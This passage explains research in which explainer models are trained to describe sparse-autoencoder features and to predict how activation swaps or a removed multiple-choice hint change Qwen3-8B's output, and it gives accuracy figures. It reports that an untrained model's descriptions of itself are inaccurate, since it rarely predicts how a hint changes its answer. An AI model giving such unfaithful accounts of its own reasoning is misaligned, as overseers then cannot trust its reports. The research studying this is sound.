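Researchers still use simulation scores, mostly for features instead of neurons. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe features that a sparse autoencoder found in Llama-3.1-8B. Activations simulated from the standard descriptions of these features had an average correlation of only 0.43 with the real ones. A copy of Llama trained on such descriptions reached 0.45 on features outside its training set. The researchers attribute this slightly higher score to errors in the standard descriptions.

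They also trained models to predict the results of interventions. In one experiment, the model under study had to complete "Paris is the capital of". The researchers replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and a second model, the explainer, had to predict whether the output would change and, if so, to what. In another, they added a hint such as "Hint: B" to a multiple-choice question, and the explainer had to predict what would happen without the hint. The table shows how often explainers were completely right about Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba.

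| Explainer | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

These predictions test causal knowledge better than simulation scores do, because they concern what an activation or a hint does to the output. The untrained model's low score also shows that its ordinary descriptions of itself can't be trusted much. Removing the hint changed the answer in roughly half of the cases, but the untrained model predicted a change in only 8.6 per cent of them.

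A correct prediction of this kind gives us a fact that could belong in an explanation, for example that the model would have output "Italy" if certain activations had come from the sentence about Rome. But the explainer supplies these facts one at a time and does not show how the activations lead to the output. It is itself a neural network, and we trust it because of its record on similar interventions. That record is weaker evidence about new kinds of intervention, so Li, Guo and colleagues recommend checking such predictions against direct experiments whenever a mistake would have serious consequences.
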